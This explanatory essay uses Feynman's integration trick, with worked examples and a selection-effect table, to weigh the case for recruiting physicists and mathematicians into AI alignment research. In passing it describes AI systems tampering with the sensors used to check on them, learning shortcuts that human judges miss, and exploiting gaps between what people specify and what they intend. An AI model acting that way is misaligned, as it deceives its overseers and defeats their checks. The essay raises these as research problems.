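# Feynman's "different box of tools" and the case for recruiting outsiders into AI alignment

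## Feynman's story and the integration method behind it

"A Different Box of Tools" is a short chapter in *Surely You're Joking, Mr. Feynman!* (1985), the memoirs of the American physicist Richard Feynman (1918–1988). Feynman explains that he got a reputation for solving integrals because he knew a method his colleagues had not learned, and they came to him only after their own methods had failed. The story is a simple model for the argument that AI alignment should recruit physicists, mathematicians and other outsiders because they would bring methods nobody in the field has tried.

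AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what people intend, including systems more capable than people. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the working definition "ensuring that AI behaves as intended", because scientists do not yet know what goals, if any, current systems have. An outsider is a researcher from another discipline who has not worked on alignment. For example, the organisers of the *AI Safety x Physics Grand Challenge*, a hackathon, set out to connect physicists with safety researchers. People disagree about whether machine learning academics count as outsiders.

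### The bored pupil

Feynman went to high school in Far Rockaway, New York, where the mathematics stopped at trigonometry, according to Physics Today's *A look inside Feynman's calculus notebook*. He taught himself some calculus from *Calculus for the Practical Man*. His physics teacher, Mr. Bader, knew this. He kept Feynman after class, told him he talked too much and made too much noise because he was bored, and gave him a university text to study at the back of the room. It was *Advanced Calculus* by Frederick Woods, which MathWorld's *Leibniz Integral Rule* dates to 1926. Feynman could talk again once he knew everything in it. While the rest of the class studied Pascal's law, he worked through Fourier series, Bessel functions, determinants and elliptic functions.

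Woods also explained how to differentiate with respect to a parameter under the integral sign, which Feynman says universities did not emphasise. Feynman used "that one damn tool again and again". At MIT, and later as a graduate student at Princeton, he met people who were stuck on an integral. They would have solved it themselves if contour integration (a technique that uses complex numbers) or a simple series expansion had been enough. Feynman tried his own method, and it often worked. In *A Different Box of Tools*, he says he got his reputation for solving integrals "only because my box of tools was different from everybody else's", and because the others had already tried all of theirs.

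The same thing happened during the war. Early in 1943 the physicist Robert Wilson sent Feynman from Princeton to Chicago to find out what the atomic bomb project there knew. He was to have each group describe a problem in enough detail that he could start work on it, and then move on to the next group. One man explained a problem that had held his group up for three months. Feynman suggested differentiating under the integral sign, and the man solved it in half an hour.

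The details of Feynman's account vary between versions. In *Los Alamos From Below*, another printing of the story, Feynman says only "Why don't you do it that way?" and does not name the method. James Gleick's biography *Genius* quotes a witness, the physicist Philip Morrison, who remembered the delay as a month. Gleick adds that Feynman split the problem into two parts and needed the trick for only one, because he could look up the other in a table of Bessel functions. So the delay was perhaps shorter than Feynman remembered, and the unfamiliar method solved only part of the problem. Morrison's recollection does support the main point, that a visitor quickly produced a result that a capable specialist had failed to get for weeks.

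### Differentiation under the integral sign

People often call the method "Feynman's trick", but it is much older than Feynman. In *Differentiating Under the Integral Sign*, the mathematician Keith Conrad dates it to 1697 and credits it to Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, one of the inventors of calculus.

A definite integral is the area under a curve between two limits. Suppose that the formula for the curve contains, besides x, a second quantity b that stays fixed while x runs from one limit to the other. A different b gives a different curve and so a different area. The area is therefore a function of b, and one can ask how fast it changes as b changes. Leibniz's rule gives the answer:

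d/db ∫ f(x, b) dx = ∫ ∂f/∂b dx

The symbol ∂f/∂b means the derivative of f with respect to b, with x treated as a constant. The rule is plausible because the area can be divided into many thin vertical strips. When b changes a little, each strip becomes a little taller or shorter, and the change in the area is the sum of the changes in the strips.

Physics LibreTexts' *Differentiating Under the Integral Sign* sets out four steps for solving integrals with the rule. First, the solver puts a parameter into the integral, so that the original problem becomes one special case. Second, the solver differentiates with respect to the parameter. Third, the solver works out the new integral, which will be easier if the parameter was well chosen. Fourth, the solver integrates the result with respect to the parameter and sets the parameter to the value that gives back the original problem.

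The area under (x² − 1)/ln x between 0 and 1 is hard to find by the usual methods. Schools teach students to look for an antiderivative, a function whose derivative is the one under the integral sign. Project Rhea's *Worked Solution using Feynman Integrals* describes the antiderivative here as ugly and involving special functions. A series expansion does not help either. Conrad notes that expanding x^b in powers and integrating term by term works only while b lies between −1 and 1. Here b = 2, which gives the series 2 − 4/2 + 8/3 − 16/4 + …, whose terms grow without limit.

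Now replace the 2 by b and call the area I(b):

I(b) = ∫₀¹ (x^b − 1)/ln x dx

Only x^b contains the parameter. Since x^b is the same as e^(b ln x), its derivative with respect to b is x^b ln x. That brings down a factor of ln x, which cancels the awkward one in the denominator:

I′(b) = ∫₀¹ (x^b ln x)/ln x dx = ∫₀¹ x^b dx = 1/(b + 1)

The last step is the ordinary power rule. A function whose derivative is 1/(b + 1) must be ln(b + 1) plus some constant. To find the constant, set b = 0. Then x^b − 1 is 1 − 1 = 0 for every x in the range, so I(0) = 0; and since ln 1 is also 0, the constant is 0. Hence

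I(b) = ln(b + 1), and I(2) = ln 3 ≈ 1.099

Anyone can check this with only a calculator. If you divide the interval from 0 to 1 into ten equal strips, use the curve's height at the middle of each strip to calculate its area, and add up the areas, the total is about 1.100.

Such checks matter because the rule can fail. According to Conrad, the rule holds if f and ∂f/∂b are both continuous in x and b together, and the absolute value of each stays below some function of x alone that has a finite integral. The worked example meets both conditions. The rule fails for f = xb³/(x² + b²)², with f set to 0 when x and b are both 0. The integral of this function from x = 0 to x = 1 has a derivative of 1/2 at b = 0, but the rule gives 0. Conrad also mentions that Augustin-Louis Cauchy, one of the founders of rigorous analysis, misapplied the method and got a finite value for an integral that has none.

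### Why the results looked like brilliance

Feynman could have solved integrals that his colleagues couldn't even if his method was worse than theirs overall. Suppose that 100 integrals come up at Princeton over a few years. The standard methods solve 90 of them. Feynman's method, used alone, solves only 40, but 4 of those are among the 10 that the standard methods can't solve.

| (invented numbers) | Feynman's method works | Feynman's method fails | Total |
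|---|---|---|---|
| Standard methods work | 36 | 54 | 90 |
| Standard methods fail | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

His colleagues keep the 90 integrals they can do and bring him the other 10. He solves 4 that all of them have failed to solve, and the 6 he cannot do don't hurt his reputation, since nobody else could do them either. His method is much narrower than theirs, and he would have failed on 60 if they had brought him all 100. He looks brilliant because they see him try only the problems they couldn't solve. His success rate on those is 40 percent, the same as on integrals in general. This is a selection effect, in which the way cases reach an observer distorts what the observer concludes.

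The gain to Princeton is the 4 in the second row, and it depends on how little the two toolkits overlap. A toolkit is the set of methods that a person or a field knows well enough to try on a new problem. Another newcomer whose method works on 80 of the 100 integrals would be twice as good as Feynman by any ordinary test, but would add nothing if all 80 were among the 90 that the standard methods already handle.

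The size of the gain also depends on the table's assumption that the leftover integrals are hard only for the standard methods. Some problems are hard for every method. If Feynman's had worked on 1 of the 10 instead of 4, his colleagues would have had far less reason to keep asking him for help. The argument for recruiting outsiders into alignment depends on the claim that the field's open problems are like those 4, hard for the standard methods but solvable with a different one.

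Feynman knew that a person's reputation can exceed their skill. In high school, a boy would bring him a geometry puzzle during first period, and he would spend fifteen or twenty minutes solving it. When others brought him the same puzzle later in the day, he gave them the answer at once. Only the first boy had seen him work it out, and Feynman says five others thought he was "a super-genius".

### Four conditions

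The method paid off because four things were true together:

1. The usual methods had failed on the problem.
2. Feynman's method was different from them.
3. The problem had a precise statement.
4. People could check the answer.

Without the first, most of his successes would have duplicated what his colleagues could do themselves, as 36 of the 40 in the table do. He also needed the second, or he would have been in the same position as the newcomer with the 80 useless integrals.

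The need for a precise statement is easy to miss because an integral always has one. Feynman's arguments with the mathematicians who shared the Princeton tea lounge were less precise. He bet that if they stated a theorem in terms he understood, he could tell them right away whether it was true. They told him that you could cut an orange into a finite number of pieces and reassemble them into one as big as the sun. He said that was impossible. They thought they had won, because the theorem is true of idealised solids, which can be divided without end. Feynman replied that they had said an orange, and nobody can cut an orange finer than its atoms. He says he "always won", which is unsurprising, since when he guessed wrong he could find something that their simplified version had left out.

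In the same lounge, Feynman claimed that he could easily calculate powers of e, and someone asked for e to the 3.3. He said 27.11. One of the mathematicians thought he was faking, so they got a printed table, and his answer matched it. He had been lucky, because he already knew that e to the 2.3 is very close to 10 and only had to multiply 10 by e and make a small correction. But the mathematicians could use the table to check his answer, whatever they thought of him. Similarly, the Chicago theorists did not have to take his method for their integral on trust.

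### What Feynman shared, and what he lacked

Feynman was a physicist helping other physicists at Chicago, so in one important respect he was not an outsider. He used their notation, had taken much the same courses, and could follow a problem as soon as someone described it. Woods's book had added one method to the education they shared. He got much less far in a subject where he lacked that background. Paul Olum, a mathematician and friend at Princeton, tried to teach him modern mathematics, but Feynman gave up when they reached homotopy groups, a topic in topology. A recruit from a distant discipline starts with a similar gap and has to close some of it before anyone can hand them a problem.

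Feynman also writes that he never learned contour integration, which means integrating a function of a complex number along a path in the plane. This cannot be literally true, since Conrad points to notes from a course Feynman taught at Cornell in 1946, and to later lectures, which show that he knew the technique. Conrad suggests that Feynman perhaps never felt he had learned it well. Feynman preferred to do without it, and once boasted that he could use other methods to do any integral that other people needed contour integration for.

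Olum took him up on this. He began with a complex function whose integral he already knew, kept only one part of it, and wrote that out as an integral with no sign of where it had come from. Feynman could not do it. The integral itself is lost, but a University of Connecticut physics handout, *The integral that stumped Feynman* (2023), shows how to build one of the same kind. By a theorem of Cauchy's, the average of a well-behaved complex function around a circle equals its value at the centre. Take f(z) = e^((2 + z)/(3 + z)) on the circle of radius 1 around 0. Its value at the centre is e^(2/3), so its integral around the full angle is 2π times that. Write out just the real part, and the result is

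∫₀^2π exp((7 + 5 cos φ)/(10 + 6 cos φ)) · cos(sin φ/(10 + 6 cos φ)) dφ = 2πe^(2/3) ≈ 12.24

The person who builds such an integral knows the answer before writing down the question, while the person who receives it sees only the left-hand side. Differentiation under the integral sign can reach the same value if one uses the radius of the circle as the parameter, but only someone who has already recognised the hidden function would think of this. Feynman's colleagues usually brought him problems on which their own methods had failed. Olum instead picked one that suited a standard method and not Feynman's, and the invented table contains 54 problems of that kind.

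## The case for recruiting outsiders for their methods

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who works mainly on theory, thinks the field has recruited people who know too few methods. His *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) starts with the old joke about a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight, because that is where the light is. Wentworth believes that most alignment researchers similarly work on problems where they can make progress and neglect the harder ones on which humanity's survival may depend.

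### Easy problems and hard ones

Wentworth explains this partly as a selection effect. He imagines two new computer science graduates, Alice and Bob. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when people can't check the report. She learns why the problem is hard, sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves into AI governance. Bob works on debate, a method in which AI systems argue with each other to help a human judge. He soon has some small results, so he carries on. Funders keep paying him, since it is easier to see that he has results than to measure whether they matter. After many such careers, most of the people left in the field are working on easy problems.

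He also thinks that newcomers flinch from the hard part of the problem. Carol, his third example, notices that a capable AI system could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. For instance, a camera might show an intact building while the real one burned. Training the system to produce good camera images would also reward tampering. Carol briefly wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without relying on the sensors. She sees nowhere to start and goes back to something easier, perhaps by assuming the difficulty away.

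According to Wentworth, once physicists understand what makes the alignment problems difficult, they usually see ways to approach them immediately, while other newcomers see nowhere to start. He has in mind the sort of people who attended ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory, many of whom were already making progress. This is weak evidence about physicists in general, because those who saw no way to approach the problems had little reason to attend.

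Wentworth blames the recruiting. In recent years, most newcomers have come through university clubs for effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. The clubs attract fairly typical science and engineering undergraduates. He thinks the hard problems need roughly the skill of a physics postdoc, a researcher who has recently finished a doctorate. He means the skill rather than the credential, and he has only an undergraduate degree himself. He says a doctorate in almost any other technical field, including machine learning, does not give people comparable general technical skill.

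### A large library of tools

Wentworth later told a commenter that he chose physics postdocs mostly for "the large volume of applied math tools they have", though he said intelligence is also necessary. He said people usually find a way into a hard alignment problem when it reminds them of something they already know about, and they then try the tools that work on that other thing.

Wentworth had given students similar advice in his *Study Guide*, under the heading "Breadth over depth". If a field's own tools were good enough for a problem, he argues, people would already understand it. So researchers have to bring tools from elsewhere, and they can't know in advance which ones. In the first exposure or two to a subject, a student learns what questions the subject covers and what tools it has. Further study teaches less and less, and the student can look up the details when a problem requires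 them. Wentworth recommends keeping 10 to 20 hard problems in mind and trying each new tool on one of them.

The reading list covers mechanics, linear algebra, economics, control theory, synthetic biology and much else. Wentworth says he had used linear algebra the day before to restate a question about abstraction as an eigenproblem, which means finding the directions that a matrix stretches without turning. He also expects a successful theory of agents to use mathematics like that of markets. The list includes practical machine learning because current AI systems provide data about agents.

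Feynman had one unusual tool, knew it thoroughly, and waited for others to bring him integrals. Wentworth's ideal researcher instead knows many tools slightly and has to notice which one fits. Noticing which tool fits may be the scarcer skill, and Wentworth says most courses do not teach it.

### Few people and few angles

Geoffrey Irving's case for recruiting outsiders does not depend on physicists being special. He was chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute when he gave a keynote talk at its Alignment Conference on 28 October 2025. *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment* (2026), a write-up of the talk mainly by Edmund Lau, puts all alignment research so far at a few thousand person-years, most of it on a handful of approaches. For comparison, a university department of 100 people would do 3,000 person-years of work in 30 years. Irving argues that because people have tried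 so few approaches, a new one may have a better chance of transforming alignment than it would have in a more mature field.

A calculation shows why that could be so. Suppose each approach solves a random fifth of a field's problems. After three approaches, about 51 percent are left. A fourth solves a fifth of those, or about 10 percent of the original total. After fifteen approaches, less than 4 percent are left, and a sixteenth solves only 0.7 percent of the original total. The numbers are invented, and the calculation, like the table of integrals example, depends on the leftover problems being hard only for the methods already tried.

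Irving's main example of what a new angle can do is public-key cryptography. Before the 1970s, two parties who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to agree on a key in private. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way for them to agree on a key even if an eavesdropper saw every message they exchanged.

Suppose a bank and a customer publicly choose the numbers 23 and 5. The customer picks a secret number, 6, raises 5 to that power, divides by 23 and sends the remainder, which is 8. The bank picks 15, does the same, and sends 19. The customer then raises 19 to the power 6, and the bank raises 8 to the power 15. Both divide by 23 again and keep the remainder. Both get 2, which is the key, because each has in effect raised 5 to the power 6 × 15. The eavesdropper has seen 23, 5, 8 and 19. The obvious way to get the key is to find which power of 5 leaves a remainder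 of 8. With 23, this is easy to do by trial and error. With a well-chosen prime number hundreds of digits long, a computer can still calculate the power quickly, but reversing the calculation takes an ordinary computer vastly longer by any published method.

The arithmetic of remainders was centuries old by then, as Leibniz's rule was when Feynman used it. The new idea was to use a calculation that is easy to do and hard to undo. Irving also mentions the PCP theorem, a result in theoretical computer science that certain proofs can be rewritten so that a checker who reads only a few randomly chosen bits will probably catch a false one.

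One weakness of the analogy is that the bank and the customer know exactly what they want, whereas Irving grants that many core concepts in alignment are still fuzzy. A precise statement was one of the four conditions that made Feynman's method work. Irving also thinks one new idea probably won't be enough. Debate and similar methods judge an AI system by its outputs, and the system could learn shortcuts that the judges don't notice. Interpretability, which looks inside a neural network to find what it represents and computes, might catch some of these, but its users still need someone to tell them which behaviour is good. Irving therefore hopes for several partial solutions that fit together. He accepts that all of them may fail, but says good evidence that alignment is very hard would still help governments and companies decide what to do.

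### Correlated ideas

Another argument applies to young fields in general, where nobody knows yet which ideas will turn out to be right. People inside the field have read the same things and talk to one another, so they share concepts, tools, analogies and even tastes. Their guesses are therefore correlated, and much of their work goes into a small part of the space of possible ideas. If each idea has a 10 percent chance of being right, ten researchers with ten independent ideas have about a 65 percent chance that at least one is right, compared with 10 percent if they all pursue the same idea.

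Outsiders make different guesses because they don't share the beliefs of a field's experts, whether false or true. In a rigorous field most of those beliefs are true, so ignorance of them usually does more harm than good. The argument for recruiting outsiders is therefore strongest in a field that has settled few questions. It also favours recruits who have spent years in a rigorous discipline far from alignment, because they bring a lot of reliable knowledge that is new to alignment researchers. One scientist who makes this argument, a senior researcher in another discipline, would like to work with them and admits that the argument may be self-serving.

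### Who has acted on the argument

The UK AI Security Institute runs a fund called the Alignment Project. Its call for applications, *The Alignment Project*, sought researchers from many fields "who may have never considered this topic before". The fund offers grants of up to £1 million, and sometimes more, and the institute lists a psychologist and a cryptographer among its advisers. The institute reports that the first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and chose 60, in fields that include mathematics, learning theory and economics. The government announced the grants on 20 February 2026 in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. By then the fund had £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The response suggests that money can attract researchers from many institutions, although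 some applicants had probably worked on alignment before.

The physics hackathon was much smaller, with $2,000 in prizes over a weekend in July 2025. The organisers, Apart Research with the research groups PIBBSS and Timaeus, argued that physicists are good at building simplified models, moving between theory and experiment, and knowing which details to ignore. They started from safety problems instead of particular physics methods to avoid restricting the solutions. People without experience of neural networks could submit a written proposal instead of a project. The organisers expected most projects to bring only incremental progress, and warned that physics terms such as "locality" may not carry over to AI systems.

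The largest sum has gone to Resolution, a nonprofit that researchers from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and from Timaeus launched in June 2026 (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 461*). Irving, a cofounder and its chief scientist according to 80,000 Hours, wrote that it was called Sequent for its first two weeks (*Geoffrey Irving’s Shortform*). Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, granted it $160 million, of which $108 million is guaranteed and $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the work needs. Resolution plans to back a range of theoretical and experimental approaches, any of which could fail. It is looking for theorists who want to move quickly and experimenters who want more rigour, and offers pay well above academic rates. Its founders already worked on alignment, so the grant supports neglected methods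 more than outsiders as such.

The best-known recruit is Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto who won the Fields Medal in July 2026, as the university confirmed in *‘Nobel Prize of mathematics’*. BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize, to join OpenAI* (2026) reported that he was joining OpenAI to work on AI safety. His career illustrates how methods can move between fields. Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026) describes his long work on the André–Oort conjecture, a problem linking arithmetic and geometry, which he and two others proved in full in 2021. In 2018, he and two other colleagues had used tools from that work in Hodge theory, another part of geometry, to prove a conjecture from the 1970s. He looks for places where his expertise is "useful but not yet used".

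Tsimerman told Quanta that mathematicians could help to understand how systems of AI agents behave, and could prove that such systems won't act in unintended ways. Luca Ambrogioni, a machine learning professor, was unimpressed by Tsimerman's move to OpenAI and compared it to "hiring Lionel Messi as project manager". A gift for pure mathematics may be of little use in a job that needs other skills. Tsimerman's success in Hodge theory shows that he can take methods from one area of mathematics to another, but alignment will be a harder test because its problems are stated less precisely than those in mathematics.

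In September 2026 Tsimerman also became scientific director of the new Mathematical AI Safety Institute. Hemmadi (2026) reported in *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* that the institute would bring up to 30 mathematics professors to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester, with an initial $10 million from Coefficient Giving. The first full semester starts in January 2027. In Be Giant's *Canada's star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*, he says that nobody yet has the right ideas for making superintelligence safe, and that mathematicians are comfortable not knowing the answers.

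The cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan founded the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) with Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI's safety team to do so. Goldwasser co-invented zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. According to RESI, early ciphers were repeatedly broken and repaired until researchers defined security precisely and built systems that met the definition under stated assumptions. The founders hope to do the same for AI safety.

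Many mathematicians could be recruited. The organisers of the Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's *Focus Period, ‘Mathematical Science of AI Safety’*, a six-week programme in late 2025, said that many wanted to contribute but had no clear way in. Since then AI systems have begun to prove major theorems, and *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* (2026), a post by an academic mathematician, describes senior colleagues leaving for AI companies. The mathematician says some of them have never thought about the risk of AI causing a catastrophe, and would rather talk them out of going than recruit them into alignment, since recruiting them seems much harder.

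### Where supporters disagree

Supporters disagree about whether outsiders' methods matter more than their ability. Wentworth mostly favors methods. One of his readers replied that the hard parts of alignment call for something else, such as originality and a willingness to stay confused for years. Einstein took about ten years to get from his first inkling of special relativity to the theory. That reader would advise against putting physics postdocs in a room and hoping for progress. If ability matters more, a funder should hire the best people from any discipline, but if methods matter more, a tenth physicist will probably add less than a first economist, because the physicists' toolkits overlap.

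An alternative to recruiting outsiders is for the field to train its own people in these methods. Wentworth thinks motivated students could learn most of them from textbooks, but he has tried training people and found no substitute for years of technical study.

They also prefer different disciplines. Wentworth and the hackathon's organisers favour physics. Irving lists complexity theorists, learning theorists, economists and cognitive scientists as well. He points out that people still spot-check the data and outputs of AI systems, so their biases affect the results, which is a problem cognitive scientists are suited to study. Irving leaves open whether capable AI systems will exploit every gap between what people specify and what they intend, and the best choice of discipline may depend on the answer. If they do, alignment is a security problem and cryptographers have the right habits.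 But training might instead pull a system towards good behaviour once it is close enough, in which case people who study how learning works would be more useful.

Finally, they disagree about where newcomers should work. Wentworth wants physicists to form a mostly separate community, because he thinks the current field would reward them for solving easy problems. Tsimerman told the *Toronto Star* that the best place for him to work on safety is inside a machine learning lab, and his institute will teach visiting mathematicians the existing theory before they try to add to it. Others would pair each outsider with experts, or keep a few places at small workshops for senior people from other disciplines, which wastes little if they have nothing to offer. A separate community would protect the newcomers' different ideas. But Feynman could help at Chicago because the people stuck on the integral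 were there to explain it to him.

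## The case for machine-learning knowledge first

Feynman already knew the physics when the Chicago theorists showed him their integral. Critics of recruiting outsiders think alignment requires a similar grounding in machine learning, meaning a working knowledge of how people train and test neural networks, gained partly by running experiments. Without it, they argue, newcomers can't tell which of their methods could work on a real system.

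### Neural networks and experiment

The AI systems people want to align are neural networks. In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later joined OpenAI's alignment team, argued that alignment is a machine learning problem. He doubted that mathematical proofs or abstract work on decision theory would solve it, because nearly all progress in deep learning had come from experiments and crude tricks. He wanted researchers to think of methods that might work on superhuman systems and test them on current ones.

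Eliezer Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, gives an example of such a trick. Each unit in a neural network passes its input through a fixed function. For decades most networks used the sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve. Networks learn much better with a cruder function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. This is because training sends a correction signal backwards through the layers, and each layer multiplies the signal by the slope of its function. The sigmoid's slope is never more than 1/4, so ten layers shrink the signal to less than a millionth of its size, if we ignore the network's other multiplications. ReLU's slope is 1 for every positive input. Any mathematician could have done this calculation, but the field took decades to find and adopt ReLU. Yudkowsky fears that alignment also has simple solutions that nobody will find in time.

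*Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) is a mathematician's survey written to recruit other mathematicians, and even its examples show how much depends on experiment. In one, researchers trained a small network to do clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 makes 2. They looked inside the network and found that it had learned to represent numbers as angles around a circle and to add the angles. A mathematician can prove that this algorithm gives the right answers, but only the experiment showed that the network uses it. On related tasks, several algorithms fit the training data equally well, and the one a network learns depends partly on the random numbers it starts with. Nobody can yet predict which it will be. This matters for safety because two networks that do equally well in training may behave differently on new inputs.

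Another of Levine's examples shows how an outside method can fail. A network with a few thousand dimensions per layer seems to represent millions of concepts. One hypothesis is that it stores each concept as a direction, with the directions not quite perpendicular. For example, five directions in a plane can point to the corners of a regular pentagon, with neighbours 72 degrees apart. If two neighbouring concepts are active together, reading the first gives 1 + cos 72° ≈ 1.31 instead of 1. The network can tolerate such errors if few concepts are active at once.

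The mathematical theory of compressed sensing shows how to recover signals of this kind exactly, but it assumes that the directions are known, and in a trained network they aren't. Other theorems show how to find the directions too, if the active concepts occur in well-spread combinations, but in real networks some concepts tend to occur together. Like Leibniz's rule, these theorems hold only under certain conditions, and here we need experiments to find out whether those conditions are met.

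Irving replies that every field makes progress on hard problems by simplifying. Physicists joke about spherical cows, and economists assume perfectly rational agents. These deliberately inaccurate models isolate one feature of a system so that theorists can prove things about it, and then someone checks whether the results hold in the full system. Irving thinks alignment needs more of them. He admits that large-scale training "is a mess", and says the Alignment Project exists partly to take academic ideas into AI companies and test them. But he thinks that if theorists find a key obstacle in a simple model, it will also be present in large-scale training. On this view, someone has to know machine learning, but it doesn't have to be the person who builds the simple model.

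### Problems that are not well posed

Outsiders also need well-posed problems, stated precisely enough that people can agree on what would count as a solution. Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), once tried to provide them. A commenter on *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* remembers that, around 2012 to 2014, MIRI often described alignment as more of a mathematics problem than a programming problem. It also tried to divide the problem into small pieces that mathematicians would enjoy.

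Yudkowsky and five co-authors solved one such piece, as Levine recounts. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both cooperated than if both defected. Suppose the players are programs that can read each other's code. A program called FairBot cooperates if it can prove, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots seem stuck, since each needs a proof that the other will cooperate.

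Löb's theorem, a result in logic, solves this. For any statement S, if the axioms prove that "if S has a proof, then S is true", they also prove S. Let S be "both FairBots cooperate". If S has a proof, each FairBot will eventually find it and cooperate, which makes S true. The axioms are strong enough to prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem they also prove S, and both FairBots find the proof and cooperate. No opponent can exploit FairBot by defecting, as long as the axioms prove only true things about the programs.

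The problem was precise and researchers could check the answer, so it met two of the four conditions for Feynman's success. But nobody can prove this kind of statement about a neural network with billions of parameters. According to the same contributor, MIRI later mostly gave up on completing its technical programme in time.

Another contributor to the 2026 discussion thought that many of MIRI's problems were either ill-defined or too hard, and a working mathematician agreed. Programs are so varied and complicated that most general questions about them are intractable. Other problems involve counterlogicals, claims about what would follow if a mathematical truth were false. For example, an agent might need to consider what would happen if its own program produced an output that it provably never produces. Before mathematicians can start on this, someone has to do the philosophical work of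 deciding what properties a good answer would have. A third contributor doubted that anyone can direct newcomers to the parts of alignment that matter. These are the opinions of a few people, and MIRI's decision doesn't show that the problems were worthless, because it was partly about how much time was left.

Irving's remedy is to write problems down clearly in the language of each discipline and to state what each formal version captures and misses. Levine's survey does much of this for mathematics. He organizes it by field, so that a logician or a geometer can find the relevant part, and ends each part with open problems for people who have never worked on AI safety. While he was writing it, Claude and GPT generated more than 100 pages of further problems, which he has put online for others to correct or solve.

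Levine's first open problem continues the work on FairBot. A real program can't search proofs of unlimited length. If FairBot searches only proofs of up to k symbols, two copies still cooperate once k is large enough, and he asks how large k must be. He suggests starting with a simple logical system and having a computer find the smallest k at which a given pair of programs cooperates.

A mathematician can solve a formal version of an alignment problem that leaves out what matters. Levine imagines a similar failure in an AI tool for proving inequalities, which correctly proves a weaker statement than the user meant. He concentrates on properties that he thinks people can define and measure, such as how well researchers can understand a system's internal workings, but he acknowledges that many safety researchers feel these properties lack something essential.

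AI systems are also becoming very good at well-posed problems. The mathematician who started the 2026 discussion describes amateurs who ask a GPT model to prove career-defining theorems and get proofs that work. If this continues, outsiders may be more useful for turning vague worries into precise problems than for solving those problems. That would strengthen the case for machine-learning knowledge, because people need it to judge what they can safely leave out when they formulate a problem.

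### Judgement

Yudkowsky thinks paying famous geniuses from other fields millions of dollars each to work on alignment would be a mistake. They made their names in fields where people can quickly tell good results from bad, and they may not do as well where feedback is slow. He expects that most of them, like their funders, wouldn't know where the real difficulties are or recognise good alignment work. He accepts that very talented people who are interested and have done the reading have a better chance than someone picked at random. He has somewhat more hope for promising to pay large rewards for good work once someone has produced it.

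In Feynman's story, the man at Chicago could check that the new method had solved his integral. Yudkowsky argues that alignment often lacks this kind of check. Machine-learning knowledge only partly makes up for that, because experiments give quick feedback about current systems, and a method that works on them may fail on more capable ones. His argument therefore also counts against hiring famous machine learning researchers.

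The reader who told Wentworth that tolerance of confusion matters more than technical skill also wanted people who can form new concepts and judge for themselves which ideas make sense. Another reader pointed out that the examples, Darwin and Einstein, were both successes. Many other people may have spent years obsessed with a problem and found nothing. Funders would have trouble telling the two groups apart, since neither has much to show during those years.

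An organiser who had recruited for the field in France told Wentworth that raw ability wasn't enough. He had sought out medallists from the International Mathematical Olympiad and students from the École normale supérieure in Paris, but the people who succeeded in alignment in the long run weren't the top students. They were motivated, had read about the subject and were willing to share their work online. This is one person's impression of a small group. It is also weak evidence for or against Wentworth's main argument, because students that young have rarely had time to learn an unusual set of methods.

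### Newcomers who make things worse

A mathematician who fails to prove a theorem usually does no harm, but work on AI safety can, according to 80,000 Hours' career guide *AI safety technical research*. Researchers disagree so much that some believe other people's approaches increase the danger. Learning machine learning also carries a risk. The guide says the best places to become a good machine learning engineer are probably the leading AI companies, where a newcomer may end up making AI systems more capable.

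One contributor to the 2026 discussion argues that the people with the best strategic judgement saw the danger early and joined the field first, so average judgement falls as the field grows. Someone replied that institutions routinely cope with this by having many technical specialists defer to a few people with good judgement. The first contributor answered that even the early researchers' judgement wasn't good enough for that, since nobody wrote down the distinction between legible and illegible safety problems until late 2025.

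A legible problem is one that company leaders and governments understand, so they may hold back an AI system until someone solves it. They may release a system with illegible problems because they don't understand those problems. Solving a legible problem can therefore bring forward the release of a system that still has illegible ones. Feynman's kind of success carries this risk because a precise problem with a checkable answer is more likely to be legible.

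Mathematicians might have unusual influence over AI. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), an essay on AI and mathematics, reports the argument that universities supply many of the AI companies' staff, that advances in AI's mathematical ability speed up AI research, and that many open safety problems are mathematical. This influence could do good or harm. But machine learning courses don't teach strategic judgement, so the potential for harm is mainly a reason to teach newcomers about the risks before they choose where to work.

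### How much grounding, and how long it takes

How much machine learning a newcomer needs depends on the work. 80,000 Hours recommends some programming, mathematics and deep learning for everyone. For experimental work, it quotes a rough test from Google DeepMind's safety team, which was interested in engineers who could reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours (300 hours is about two months of full-time work). Theorists need less engineering and more knowledge of AI safety. The Alignment Research Center, a theoretical research nonprofit, was willing to hire people with no research background. It looked for creativity, broad knowledge of mathematics and computer science, experience with things like proving theorems, and evidence of having thought a lot about alignment.

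According to an 80,000 Hours guide, some very able researchers from other quantitative fields have switched to AI safety in under a year. Other people may need several years, and a doctorate takes four to six. The fast cases are encouraging, but the guide doesn't report how many people tried. It suggests that people test their fit for theory by spending 10 to 100 hours reading about one topic, then a similar amount of time trying to come up with new ideas on it.

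The programming probably takes less time now than when DeepMind's team proposed its test. Levine reports that by May 2026 AI systems could complete software tasks that take a skilled person about sixteen hours, with a success rate of about half. A newcomer can leave much of the coding to AI, but still has to decide which experiment is worth running and whether the result means what it seems to mean.

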